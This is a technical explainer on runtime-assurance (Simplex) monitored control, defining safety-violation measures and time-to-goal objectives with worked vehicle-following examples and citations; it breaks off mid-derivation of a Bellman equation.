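# Safety Violations and Time to Goal in Monitored Control: Defining and Weighing the Two Objectives

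## What a monitored controller does and why its two objectives conflict

Monitored control is a way to run a machine under a controller that nobody has proven safe. This *main controller*, which may be a neural network, a large piece of software or a human pilot, pursues the goal. The *monitor* checks each action the main controller proposes and can override it. When it does, a simpler *backup controller* takes over. The backup controller is known to keep the system safe if it starts from one of a certain set of states. Engineers judge the arrangement on two objectives: how often the system enters a forbidden state and how long it takes to reach its goal. Researchers also call the arrangement runtime assurance, and the monitor a shield or a safety filter.

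The design comes from the Simplex architecture. According to Crenshaw (2008), Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* described the architecture as a switch between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem. Seto, Krogh and colleagues had already used it in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998) to introduce new control software while a system was running. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) cites the Boeing 777 as an example. Its sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that a second controller, built on the older control laws of the 747, can handle.

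### One decision, step by step

In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) simulate one vehicle following another. The leader drives at constant speed, and the follower tries to stay at a point some distance behind it. A crude main controller accelerates fully when the follower is behind that point and brakes fully when the follower is past it. The backup controller sets the acceleration in proportion to the errors in position and speed. A violation occurs when the follower comes within a fixed, smaller distance of the leader.

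The monitor repeats one cycle many times a minute:

1. It reads the state, which here means the gap to the leader and the speed at which the gap is closing.
2. It receives the action that the main controller proposes, say full acceleration for the next half second.
3. It predicts the state to which that action would lead, and checks whether the backup controller could still prevent a violation from there.
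4. If so, it passes the action on unchanged. If not, it substitutes the backup controller's action. Each such occasion is an *intervention*.

This example illustrates the third step with constructed numbers. The main controller aims for a gap of 10 m, any gap below 5 m is a violation, and the follower can accelerate or brake at 5 m/s². The backup controller brakes until the follower matches the leader's speed, then holds that speed. At a closing speed of *w* m/s, braking at *a* m/s² uses up *w*²/(2*a*) metres of the gap. The table shows what happens if the follower starts 30 m behind the leader, closing at 10 m/s, and the main controller runs without intervention.

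| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Distance left before a violation (m) | Distance that braking needs (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 24.4 | 12.5 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| 1.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| 1.5 | 9.4 | 17.5 | 4.4 | 30.6 |

At time 0, the monitor predicts the state in the second row. Braking would still work from there, so the monitor allows the action. At 0.5 s, it predicts the state in the third row, where braking needs 22.5 m and only 12.5 m remain, so it overrides the action. The monitor doesn't need to evaluate whether accelerating was a good idea. Sha's rule is to reject a command that might lead to instability and accept every other command.

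Designs differ in how the monitor checks actions and what it does when a check fails. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019), the main controller must supply a sequence of future actions. The monitor simulates the sequence to see whether it leads back to the region where the backup controller guarantees safety. If it does, the monitor applies the first action and stores the rest. If it does not, the monitor plays out the sequence it stored one step earlier, which does lead back, and then leaves the backup controller in charge permanently. A single failed check can therefore end the pursuit of the goal. Other monitors take over only temporarily. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes one on F-16 fighters that pulls the aircraft out of a dive and returns control to the pilot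 once the aircraft is clear of the ground. Some monitors never switch controllers and instead pass on the safe action closest to the proposed one.

### States, policies and expected values

The *state* is the information about the system at one moment that matters for its future. The *unsafe set*, *B*, contains the states that the system must not enter, and the *goal set*, *G*, contains the states that count as arrival. Neither set has to be defined by location. For example, *B* can include states in which the fuel tank is empty.

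A *policy*, written π, is a rule for choosing what to do next. In a monitored system the choice is often only between two controllers, so the monitor's switching rule is a policy. A policy may use the whole history of the run and may include a random draw. Miller and colleagues call a policy *stationary* if its choice depends only on the current state and is always the same in that state.

The standard model for such problems is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions and, for each state *s* and action *a*, the probabilities *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) of the possible next states *s*′. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the present state and action. This is why the follower's state has to include the closing speed. A shrinking 20 m gap and a growing 20 m gap lead to different next states, but they would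 count as the same state if only the gap were recorded. The table above is a special case in which each action has exactly one possible outcome.

Once a policy is fixed, every possible run has a probability. The *expected value* of a quantity *X* under the policy, written E_π[*X*], is the average of *X* over all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities. If a policy has a 4% probability of entering *B* in each run, the expected number of runs with a violation among 1,000 is 40, though the actual number may be higher or lower. Miller and colleagues call a policy safe only if its probability of entering *B* is zero.

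Many methods also attach a *reward* *r*(*s*, *a*) to each step and look for the policy with the highest expected total. The reward can represent time spent in a target region, use of the main controller or, as a negative value, fuel use. To keep the total finite over an endless run, a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*t*, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

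### Overriding too late and overriding too early

The third row of the follower's table shows why a monitor cannot wait for a violation before it acts. The follower is still 12.5 m short of a violation, but no action open to it can prevent one. Hobbs and colleagues give a starker example: a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not yet hit anything. At each distance from the wall, the car can stop in time only up to some maximum speed, and above that speed a collision is unavoidable.

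So a monitor that checks only whether the next state is outside the unsafe set can fail. In the follower's case, it would pass the first three actions and first reject an action at 1.5 s, one second after the last decision at which an override would have worked. Miller and colleagues give an example with three states. The main controller's action leads from the start to a second state, which is safe, but every action from the second state leads into the unsafe set. Checking more steps ahead does not solve the problem in general, because for any number of steps there is a system in which a violation becomes unavoidable earlier than the monitor can detect it. The monitor has to check what the backup controller can still achieve, which leads to the idea of a recoverable set, the set of safe states from which the backup controller keeps the system safe forever.

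Some fallbacks don't have this problem. Sha illustrates the Simplex idea with a program that sorts a list. A fast, unverified routine runs first, and a checker tests its output. If the output is wrong or late, a slow, verified routine sorts the list instead. This fallback works no matter how late it starts, so a bad main routine only delays the result. In a moving vehicle, the fallback can fail if the monitor waits too long to switch to it.

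The obvious remedy is to override earlier, but that increases the time to goal. Suppose the follower's sensor may overstate the gap by 4 m. To be safe, the monitor must subtract 4 m from the distance left. This changes its first decision, because the predicted state then leaves 15.4 m and braking needs 15.6 m. The monitor overrides at time 0, when in most runs the main controller could have continued for another half second. Approximations in the safety proof have the same effect. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, note that errors accumulate when engineers compute the set of states from which the backup controller is safe. The computed set is then too small, so the monitor hands over control more often than necessary.

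The car-following simulations of Miller and colleagues show both kinds of error. A monitor that simulated the main controller's future path left that controller in charge 66 to 70% of the time, and the follower came too close to the leader in two of the three starting conditions. A monitor that computed all the states the follower might reach left the main controller in charge only 12 to 19% of the time, and the follower still came too close in one condition. A switching policy that the researchers trained by trial and error in simulation left the main controller in charge 54 to 72% of the time without a violation. Three starting conditions are a small sample, but they are enough to show that caution does not guarantee safety and that a badly designed monitor can do poorly on both objectives.

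The share of time under the main controller also does not measure progress towards the goal. When the same researchers rewarded the switching policy for keeping the follower near its target point, it used the main controller just 5.6% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a policy rewarded for using that controller. The follower's average distance from the leader was nearly the same under both policies, at 11.6 and 12.3 respectively, so the crude main controller apparently helped little in this task. If arrival matters, the specification should therefore measure the time to the goal directly.

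Early overrides can even reduce safety if people can switch the monitor off. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to disable it. The system's designers had asked test pilots to fly at the ground and start a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, they chose a margin of 1.5 seconds, so an automatic recovery is not considered a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would work. The right margin depends on how much harm an interruption does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the aircraft with a lift, where it is acceptable for the doors to reopen for no reason because the passengers lose little and can usually take the stairs.

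Hobbs and colleagues also write that separating the two jobs lets a designer avoid the usual trade-off between performance and safety. That is a fair claim about the engineering work, because a team can tune or replace the main controller without repeating the safety proof. But the trade-off returns when the system runs, in the choice of when to override the main controller. A backup controller that can rescue the system from more states eases the trade-off, because the monitor can wait longer before overriding. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) proposes a method for designing backup controllers that cover the largest possible safe region and bring the system back within a deadline, and criticises existing methods for setting no such deadline.

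A monitor usually guarantees that the system avoids violations, but not that it reaches the goal. A violation happens at a definite moment, so a monitor can test whether an action makes one unavoidable. Failure to arrive has no such moment unless there is a deadline, because the system may still reach the goal however long a run has lasted. Abate and colleagues leave requirements of this second kind out of their monitor because guaranteeing arrival would essentially require them to design the whole controller, which they set out to avoid. They also observe that running the backup controller at every step is a trivial way to stay safe. Doing so confines the system to the region the backup controller can handle, so the system cannot reach a goal outside that region.

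### Four routes, or staying put

A small constructed example makes it possible to compare different rules for resolving the conflict. A vehicle can take one of four routes to its destination, or wait where it is. It enters the unsafe set when it passes too close to another vehicle. The system records the entry but the run continues, so a violation does not change the arrival time.

| Option (constructed example) | Time to goal | Probability of entering the unsafe set |
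| --- | --- | --- |
| Route 1 | 10 s | 4% |
| Route 2 | 14 s | 1% |
| Route 3 | 20 s | 0.7% |
| Route 4 | 30 s | 0.1% |
| Wait | never arrives | 0% |

Each row is one policy. The rows could describe different roads, or a single road under monitors that override earlier and earlier. The last row would then be a backup controller that keeps the vehicle parked.

Each row has a longer time and a lower probability of a violation than the row before it, so of any two options, one is faster and the other is safer. The reduction in risk per added second varies. Moving from route 1 to route 2 adds 4 seconds and lowers the risk by three percentage points, while adding another 6 seconds lowers it by only 0.3 points.

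An option is *Pareto-optimal* when no other option is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. All five rows are Pareto-optimal when compared with each other. A route with a time of 22 s and a risk of 0.8% would not be, because route 3 is both faster and safer. A designer who cares only about time and violations can reject that route without deciding how much a second is worth. Choosing among the other five requires either that decision or a rule that replaces it, such as a ban on violations, a budget for them, a penalty for each or a strict priority for safety.

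## Defining a violation and the time to the goal

The comparison of the four routes used one definition of risk and one of time without examining either. The risk column shows only whether the vehicle enters the unsafe set during a trip, not how often, for how long or how deeply. The time column is based on the assumption that every vehicle that starts a route arrives. Both columns could use other definitions, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two policies.

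### Measures of a violation

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) describes the unsafe set with a *margin function* *g*(*s*), which is negative in every unsafe state and zero or positive in every other state. For the follower in the earlier example, which must keep a gap of at least 5 m, *g* can be the gap minus 5 m. A gap of 4.8 m then gives a margin of −0.2 m, so the follower is 0.2 m inside the unsafe set.

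The table compares three constructed runs. In one, the follower drifts just inside the limit and stays there for a while. In another, it dips inside twice, and in the last, it lunges towards the leader and brakes late.

| Run | Entries | Time inside (s) | Greatest depth (m) | Closing speed at each entry (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drift | 1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Two dips | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
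| Lunge | 1 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6 |

Miller and colleagues ask only whether a run enters the unsafe set at all, and by that measure the three runs are equally bad. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) applies the same rule to software agents that work through long tasks, and still counts a violation if the agent later repairs the damage. This measure suits harms that are complete the moment they occur, such as a crash or a leaked password, but nothing the system does after the first entry changes the score. If tailgating saves time, a policy that minimises time and this measure gains nothing by backing off once it is too close.

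If violations are counted by entries, the drift and the lunge tie, and both rank better than the two dips. One long stay therefore ranks better than two brief ones, and a follower that has already entered can keep its count at one by not leaving. A noisy distance sensor can also inflate the count. A follower that hovers around 5 m may register dozens of entries unless the specification says how long it must stay outside before the next entry counts as new.

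Time inside the unsafe set reverses that order, with the two dips best and the drift worst. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common forms of safety limit, one of which caps the expected number of steps spent in the unsafe set. Standard algorithms can handle this form because the steps add up over a run as rewards do. Time inside is a sensible measure when harm builds up with exposure, as with heat or radiation, but elsewhere it can reward speeding. A vehicle that crosses a forbidden strip 10 m wide spends 2 seconds inside at 5 m/s and half a second at 20 m/s, so the faster crossing scores better even if there are people in the strip.

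Depth ranks the drift first and the lunge last. *Trajectory Optimization Under Stochastic Dynamics Leveraging Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2025) measures depth by the worst value that a run's safety constraint takes at any step. A long shallow stay then counts no more than a brief touch of the same depth, and after one deep entry, shallower ones add nothing to the score. A margin has the advantage of also separating runs on the same side of the line. Miller and colleagues record the shortest time to collision in each run, with negative values for violations. Two of their violating runs scored −82 and −576 milliseconds, which a yes-or-no measure would treat as equal.

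The units of the margin also matter, because two margin functions can mark the same states as unsafe and still rank the violations differently. In metres, a 3 m gap closing at 1 m/s is a deeper violation than a 4 m gap closing at 8 m/s. In time to collision, the second violation is deeper, because the follower would hit the leader after half a second instead of 3 seconds.

A measure of severity assigns an amount of harm to each violation. One candidate is the square of the closing speed, because the energy of a collision grows with it. Its sum over entries is 1 for the drift, 8 for the two dips and 36 for the lunge. Wachi and colleagues describe a general form of such a measure, in which each step has a cost between 0 and 1 and the specification limits the expected total. Adding up harm lets enough small violations equal a large one, so 36 entries at walking pace would count the same as the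 lunge. Whoever sets the costs has to decide whether that is acceptable.

Some rules apply to a stretch of time rather than a single state. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed over a set period exceeds a limit. The violation can't be detected from a single speed reading, so the method labels whole runs and parts of runs as safe or unsafe. A designer can also add information to the state, such as the distance covered during the last minute. This turns the rule into an ordinary unsafe set but makes the model larger.

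### Limits per step, per run and per lifetime

A limit also needs a time period. Suppose a monitor lets the system violate its limit with probability *p* at each step, independently of all other steps. The probability of at least one violation in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 1 in 10,000 and two steps a second, the risk grows as follows.

| Steps | Operating time | Probability of a violation if steps are independent | Upper limit without that assumption |
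| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 50 seconds | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 8 minutes | 9.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 83 minutes | 63.2% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 14 hours | 99.995% | 100% |

The last column comes from the *union bound*, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to extend a guarantee for the next few steps to a whole period of driving. The total risk grows at most in proportion to time. The bound is useful for short periods, but at 10,000 steps it reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

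The true figure may be far lower than either column suggests, because lifetime risk depends on how violations cluster as well as on the rate per step. If one vehicle in 10,000 leaves the factory with a faulty sensor and violates the limit at every step, while the others never do, then a vehicle picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 risk of a violation at each step and the same risk over its whole life.

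*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* replaces independence with a weaker assumption, that the chance of a violation is at least ε at every safety-critical opportunity, whatever has happened before. The probability of getting through *n* opportunities without a violation is then at most (1 − ε)^*n*. Here *n* counts opportunities, not steps. A vehicle that takes 10,000 steps on a mostly empty road may come near another vehicle in only 50 of them. If the chance of a violation is 1 in 10,000 per opportunity, its risk over the trip is about 0.5%, compared with about 63% if every step were an opportunity.

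Designers can also use the system's lifetime to set the risk allowed at each step. Allowing one in a million at each step keeps the total risk below 1% over 10,000 steps. If the lifetime has no fixed end, a constant allowance does not work, because its sum grows without limit. *RECREG* (2026) proves that a monitor can still meet an overall limit of ε if its allowances for all future steps add up to no more than ε and the backup controller meets that limit from every starting state. For example, a monitor with a 1% limit could allow 0.5% at the first step, 0.25% at the second, and so on. By the twentieth step the allowance is about one in 100 million. The system uses up most of its allowance early and has to run ever more cautiously afterwards, which few operators would want.

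The same arithmetic applies across runs. Route 4 has a 0.1% risk of a violation per trip, so a vehicle that takes it twice a day for ten years will average about seven violations and is almost certain to have at least one.

### Expected amounts and probabilities

A limit on the *expected* amount of violation and a limit on the *probability* of any violation can accept different policies. Suppose one policy enters the unsafe set in 1% of runs and stays for 50 steps each time, while another enters in 40% of runs for a single step. Their expected numbers of unsafe steps per run are 0.5 and 0.4. A limit of 0.45 expected steps therefore rejects the first policy and accepts the second, even though the second violates in 40 times as many runs.

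Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of entering the unsafe region during a run is at most the expected number of steps spent there, since every run that enters it spends at least one step inside. Limiting the expected number to 0.01 therefore guarantees an entry probability of at most 1%. They add that most researchers limit the expected number of steps instead or make simplifying assumptions, because the probability for a whole run is hard to handle directly. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also stress that the two kinds of limit are not equivalent. Their training method accepts either kind, and they used it for a humanoid robot and a small drone.

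Limits on expected values also constrain single runs only weakly. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with a system that can repeat an action any number of times before stopping, gaining one unit of reward and suffering one unit of damage each time. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy repeats the action five times and stops, so every run has exactly 5 units of damage. If only the expected damage must not exceed 5, the best policy in the paper continues with probability 5/6 each time. Its average damage and reward are also 5, but a sixth of its runs have no damage, a third have more than 5 units, and about one in 38 has 20 or more. Oh and colleagues object to expected limits because a small average can include rare catastrophes.

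Discounting makes a limit weaker still. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for 0.7% of an immediate one, so a policy certain to crash at step 500 would satisfy a discounted limit of 1%. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the effect by treating the discount as a chance that the run ends at random, here 1% at every step. Most runs would then end before reaching the crash. The paper proves that limits on survival at every moment imply a limit on this discounted survival, but that the converse is false. Discounted limits are easier to compute and fit a system that may stop at any moment, but a system that will keep running should have an undiscounted limit on violations.

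### Probability one and bounded disturbances

"Complete safety" can mean two things that are easy to confuse. Oh and colleagues require that the system stay out of the unsafe set for all time *with probability one*. The other meaning is that the system stays safe *under every disturbance within stated bounds*, for example every error of up to 4 m in the distance reading. Unlike the first, this definition doesn't require a probability model, but it gives no guarantee if an error exceeds the bound.

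In a model with finitely many possible outcomes at each step, the claims are equivalent if the bounds allow exactly the outcomes that have a positive probability. Any possible violation happens after a finite number of steps, so it has a positive probability, and a policy that is safe with probability one must exclude it. The exact probabilities therefore don't matter for this kind of safety. The guarantee still holds if an engineer puts the chance of a gust at 1% when it is 10%, but it may fail if the engineer leaves the gust out of the model.

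When a disturbance has no largest value, a monitor can be safe under every error within its bounds and still have a positive probability of a violation. For example, if the error in the distance reading follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m, the reading overstates the gap by more than 4 m about once in 30,000 readings. At two readings a second, that is roughly once every four hours. A monitor that subtracts 4 m from every reading would still overestimate the gap in those cases.

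Reaching a goal with probability one is different from reaching it in every case. Suppose a gate opens with probability one half at each attempt. A vehicle that keeps trying gets through with probability one, after two attempts on average. But nothing rules out the gate staying shut every time, so arrival is not guaranteed in every case.

### Why the expected time can be infinite

The time to goal, *T*, is the time from the start of a run until the system first reaches a state in the goal set *G*. If it never does, *T* is infinite. The expected value E_π[*T*], the natural summary for a policy, is therefore infinite if any positive fraction of runs never reach *G*, even one in a billion.

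Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, study planning with *dead ends*, states from which no policy has any chance of reaching the goal. The standard model for reaching a goal at the lowest expected cost, the *stochastic shortest path* problem, excludes dead ends because it assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. Kolobov and colleagues mention a Mars rover and a robot in a building with staircases as cases where this assumption fails.

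If the system can avoid all dead ends from its starting state, the expected time can still rank policies, but imperfectly. It is finite for policies that are certain to arrive and infinite for all others, so a policy that arrives within a minute in all but one of a billion runs ranks below a policy that always takes a year. If the system cannot avoid dead ends with certainty, every policy has an infinite expected time and the measure cannot rank them. For example, if a violation on any of the four routes wrecked the vehicle instead of only being recorded, all four routes would have an infinite expected time, and so would waiting in place.

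Monitors can also create dead ends. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) distinguishes between states from which no policy can reach the goal and states from which a particular policy cannot. If a backup controller keeps a vehicle parked on an open road, the vehicle is in the second kind of state, because it could drive on under another policy. The monitor of Abate and colleagues can leave the backup controller in charge permanently, so the expected time to the goal may be infinite even on a road without hazards.

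### Three repairs

Each of the usual fixes replaces *T* with something that has a finite average. A constructed example shows how they work. On nine days out of ten, a road is clear and the trip takes 10 seconds. On the tenth, a queue makes the trip take 60 seconds. One policy waits in the queue, while another parks permanently when it meets one.

| Measure | Waits in the queue | Parks for good |
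| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of arrival | 100% | 90% |
| Expected time, all runs | 15 s | infinite |
| Mean time of the runs that arrive | 15 s | 10 s |
| Mean time with each run capped at 30 s | 12 s | 12 s |
| Mean time with each run capped at 100 s | 15 s | 19 s |
| Mean of 0.99^*T* (higher is better) | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The expected time ranks these policies correctly only because one of them always arrives. If both also had a one-in-a-million chance of a permanent breakdown, both expected times would be infinite, while the other rows would hardly change.

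Averaging only the runs that arrive makes the parking policy look a third faster than the other policy, although both take the same time on a clear road. The parking policy fails in the runs that would have been slow, so its average leaves them out. A monitor that locks the system into its backup mode whenever conditions become difficult would look faster for the same reason. Otsubo describes an existing objective that also counts the time failed runs use before they fail. This does not help, because if the vehicle parks 2 seconds into the trip, its average falls further, to 9.2 seconds. Such averages make sense only alongside the probability of arrival. Kolobov and colleagues compare policies by that probability first and use the average only to break ties, while Otsubo minimises the average among policies whose probability of failure stays below a chosen limit. A 5% limit would exclude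 the parking policy.

A cap counts every run that takes longer than some maximum, including one that never arrives, as taking that maximum. The average is then finite for every policy, but the result depends on the cap, as the table shows. With a 30-second cap, a vehicle that arrives after a minute counts the same as one that never arrives, so the two policies tie. The cap therefore has to be longer than the longest arrival time that still has some value.

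Kolobov and colleagues apply their cap to the expected cost from each state, so the system gives up and incurs a fixed penalty once the expected cost of continuing is at least as high. They show that even a cap well above the cost of a normal run can hide failures. In their example the cap is 4. One action costs 1 and leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability, so its expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The other action always reaches the goal and costs 3. The two actions therefore have the same expected cost, although the first fails in half of all runs.

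Discounting gives a run the value γ^*T*, which is close to 1 for an early arrival, lower for a late one and 0 for a failure. It ranks the two policies in the table correctly, but it can rank a risky route above a sure one when the sure route is slow. With γ = 0.99 per second, a certain arrival after 100 seconds has a value of 0.37. A gamble that arrives after 10 seconds half the time and otherwise never arrives has a value of 0.45, so discounting ranks the gamble higher.

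Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, study this effect for robots that can fall down slopes or stairs. They show that with discounting, the best plan may fail to reach the goal even when another plan is certain to reach it, whether the robot receives a reward at the goal or a penalty for each action. Penalizing each action without discounting avoids the problem as long as some plan is certain to reach the goal, which is also the condition for the expected time to be usable.

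Discounting favors an uncertain arrival time over a certain one with the same average. An even chance of arriving after 10 or 190 seconds takes 100 seconds on average, but with γ = 0.99 it is worth as much as a certain arrival after 64 seconds. Some operators may have such preferences, as when a result loses most of its value within a minute, but there is no general reason to assume them. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that nobody has established that fixed discounting is suitable for general use, for example as a model of what people want.

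Of the three, a generous cap seems the safest default for a single number, because it at least makes explicit how bad a failure is. The probability of arrival still needs to be reported separately, as the example with two equal actions shows.

The specification must also define how to count time after a violation. Oh and colleagues describe a common training rule that ends the run at the first violation. If the system receives positive rewards during the run, it loses future rewards when the run ends, so the rule discourages violations. If the system is penalized for every second until arrival, the same rule encourages them. A vehicle 60 seconds from its goal would avoid 60 seconds of penalties by crashing. A run that ends in a violation should therefore count as a failure to arrive, not as a short run.

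### Main-controller use as a substitute

Designers can avoid these difficulties by measuring the share of time the main controller stays in charge. The monitor can compute this figure at any moment without a definition of the goal. The argument for this measure is that the main controller exists to pursue the goal, so a larger share should mean better performance.

Miller and colleagues compared a policy trained for main-controller use with one trained for position, and the comparison tests this assumption. The position policy earned a point for every step the follower spent in a region around its target point. They ran the comparison on car following, vehicles that follow a leader around circular paths, and aircraft that avoid obstacles. They also ran the monitor that computes all the states the follower might reach. Each figure is an average over 100 scenarios with random parameters, and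 none of these runs had a violation.

| Scenario | Monitor | Main-controller use | Mean distance to the leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car following | Trained for use | 65.3% | 12.3 |
| | Trained for position | 5.6% | 11.6 |
| | Computes reachable states | 19.5% | 19.5 |
| Circular paths | Trained for use | 56.6% | 176.9 |
| | Trained for position | 13.3% | 222.8 |
| | Computes reachable states | 7.4% | 99.0 |
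| Aircraft | Trained for use | 89.0% | 391.1 |
| | Trained for position | 59.5% | 387.5 |
| | Computes reachable states | 48.1% | 651.2 |

Main-controller use does not consistently predict distance. In the first two scenarios, the monitor that used the main controller least kept the follower closest. Among the aircraft, the monitor that used it least left the follower by far the furthest away. Distance is also an imperfect measure, since on the circular paths the policy trained for position ended up further from the leader than the policy trained for use. A follower can be near the leader and still outside the target region, and Miller and colleagues do not report how long the followers spent in that region in these runs. The experiment therefore shows that use and position are different objectives, but not how much performance a designer loses by choosing the wrong one.

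The share of time that the main controller is in charge is a poor measure of speed, even if the main controller is always better than the backup. Suppose a run needs 2 seconds of intervention. If the run lasts 10 seconds, the main controller is in charge for 80% of the time. If the vehicle moves slowly and takes 100 seconds, the share rises to 98%. A reward for each step under the main controller has the same flaw, because a longer run earns more reward.

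Progress towards the goal is a better substitute, but it also needs care. In one of the tasks that Oh and colleagues use, the robot earns a reward at each step in proportion to how much closer it has come to the goal, plus a bonus on arrival. Without discounting, the progress rewards add up to the distance between start and goal, whether the robot takes ten seconds or ten minutes. Their total shows that the robot arrived but not how quickly, so the specification must also measure time.

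### What a specification must state

The following example checklist has invented entries for the vehicle from the four routes. It does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

| Item to state | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
| Unsafe set and its margin | Gap to any other vehicle below 5 m; the margin is the gap minus 5 m |
| Measure of violation | Whether a trip contains any entry; the smallest gap also goes on record |
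| Form of the limit | Probability of at least one entry, without discounting |
| Period of the limit | Service life of 7,300 trips, with an estimate of encounters per trip |
| Uncertainty covered | Every distance error up to 4 m; other traffic according to a stated probability model |
| Goal set and clock | From departure until the vehicle first stands in its bay, including time under the backup controller |
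| After a violation | The trip continues if the vehicle can still drive; otherwise it counts as a failure to arrive |
| Trips that do not arrive | Counted as 120 s, with the probability of arrival reported separately |
| Main-controller use | Recorded to help engineers find unnecessary interventions, but not part of the objective |

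## Ruling violations out and optimising what remains

A ban on violations needs no exchange rate between risk and time. The designer discards every policy that has any chance of entering the unsafe set *B* and picks the best of the rest. If *J*(π) is the quantity to maximise, such as an expected discounted reward, the problem is

maximise *J*(π) over all policies π for which P_π(the system ever enters *B*) = 0.

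A policy that enters *B* even once in a billion runs is ruled out, however quickly it reaches the goal. If every policy has some chance of entering *B*, no policies are left to choose from, and Miller and colleagues give the problem a value of minus infinity.

If a model has finitely many states and discounted rewards, and at least one safe policy exists, then a best safe policy exists. Miller and colleagues prove this by showing that a large enough penalty on unsafe states has the same effect as a ban. They also show that the best policy can be stationary, so the monitor needs no memory and no random draws. To see why, suppose we delete every action that might lead to a state from which no policy can rule out a violation. Finding those actions is the hard part, but once they are deleted, what remains is an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a best stationary policy when rewards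 are discounted.

### The recoverable set and the largest safe set

Miller and colleagues show what can go wrong with two three-state systems that differ only in the transition from the middle state under the main controller. Each step earns a reward of 1 under the main controller and 0 under the backup controller.

| Current state | Backup controller leads to | Main controller leads to, one-way system | Main controller leads to, return system |
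| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Start | Middle | Middle |
| Middle | Unsafe | Unsafe | Start |

In the earlier example of the one-way system, the monitor checks only whether the next state is safe. It allows the main controller's first action, after which the run is certain to fail, although the backup controller could have kept the system at the start forever.

To prevent this, the monitor can instead check whether the next state is in a recoverable set. A set *R* of safe states is recoverable if the backup controller's action leads from every state in *R* to a state in *R*. The monitor allows the main controller's action only if it leads to a state in *R*. A system that starts in *R* therefore stays in *R*, whichever controller acts. In the one-way system, *R* contains only the start, so the monitor always chooses the backup controller. The reward is 0, which is the most any safe policy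 could earn.

In the return system, *R* again contains only the start, because the backup controller would fail from the middle state. The monitor again refuses every action of the main controller and earns 0. But if the main controller acts at every step, the system alternates between the start and the middle state, never enters the unsafe state and earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

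The monitor loses this reward because it checks whether one particular backup controller can keep the system safe. The largest safe set contains every state from which at least one policy can do so. In a small model, we can find this set by starting with all safe states and repeatedly removing any state in which every action might lead out of the set, until no such state is left. This removes the middle state in the one-way system but nothing in the return system. The return system's middle state therefore belongs to the largest safe set but to no recoverable set.

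A monitor that uses the largest safe set needs a safe action for every state in it. In the middle state of the return system, the only safe action is the main controller's, so safety would depend on the component that nobody has proven safe. In some systems, this is a good reason to accept a smaller set. In others, a better backup controller makes the recoverable set as large as the largest safe set. The follower's backup controller brakes at 5 m/s², the vehicle's maximum, so its recoverable set is already the largest safe set. If it braked at 2.5 m/s², a follower closing at 10 m/s would need 20 m instead of 10 m to stop closing. The monitor would then override the main controller at this speed whenever less than 20 m remained, even though braking at 5 m/s² would still work down to 10 m.

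### Training the main controller behind the filter

Oh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, overriding a controller causes no loss of performance relative to the best policy that never violates.

An action is safe if every state it might lead to lies in the largest safe set. A *perfect filter* passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. The main controller learns by trial and error with this filter in place, and later runs with the same filter. According to the theorem, if the controller's return is within ε of the highest possible with the filter, then the controller and filter together achieve a return within ε of the best safe policy's. No violation occurs during training either. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place.

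The theorem assumes that:

- every run starts in the largest safe set;
- rewards are bounded and discounted;
- the dynamics, the rewards and the filter do not change over time;
- a perfect filter exists.

Convergence also requires whatever the learning algorithm normally needs, such as enough exploration.

The proof compares two equations. The value *V*(*s*) of a state is the highest expected discounted reward obtainable from it. For policies that never violate, it satisfies the Bellman equation

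*V*(*s*) = max over safe actions *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[*V*(*s*′)] ].

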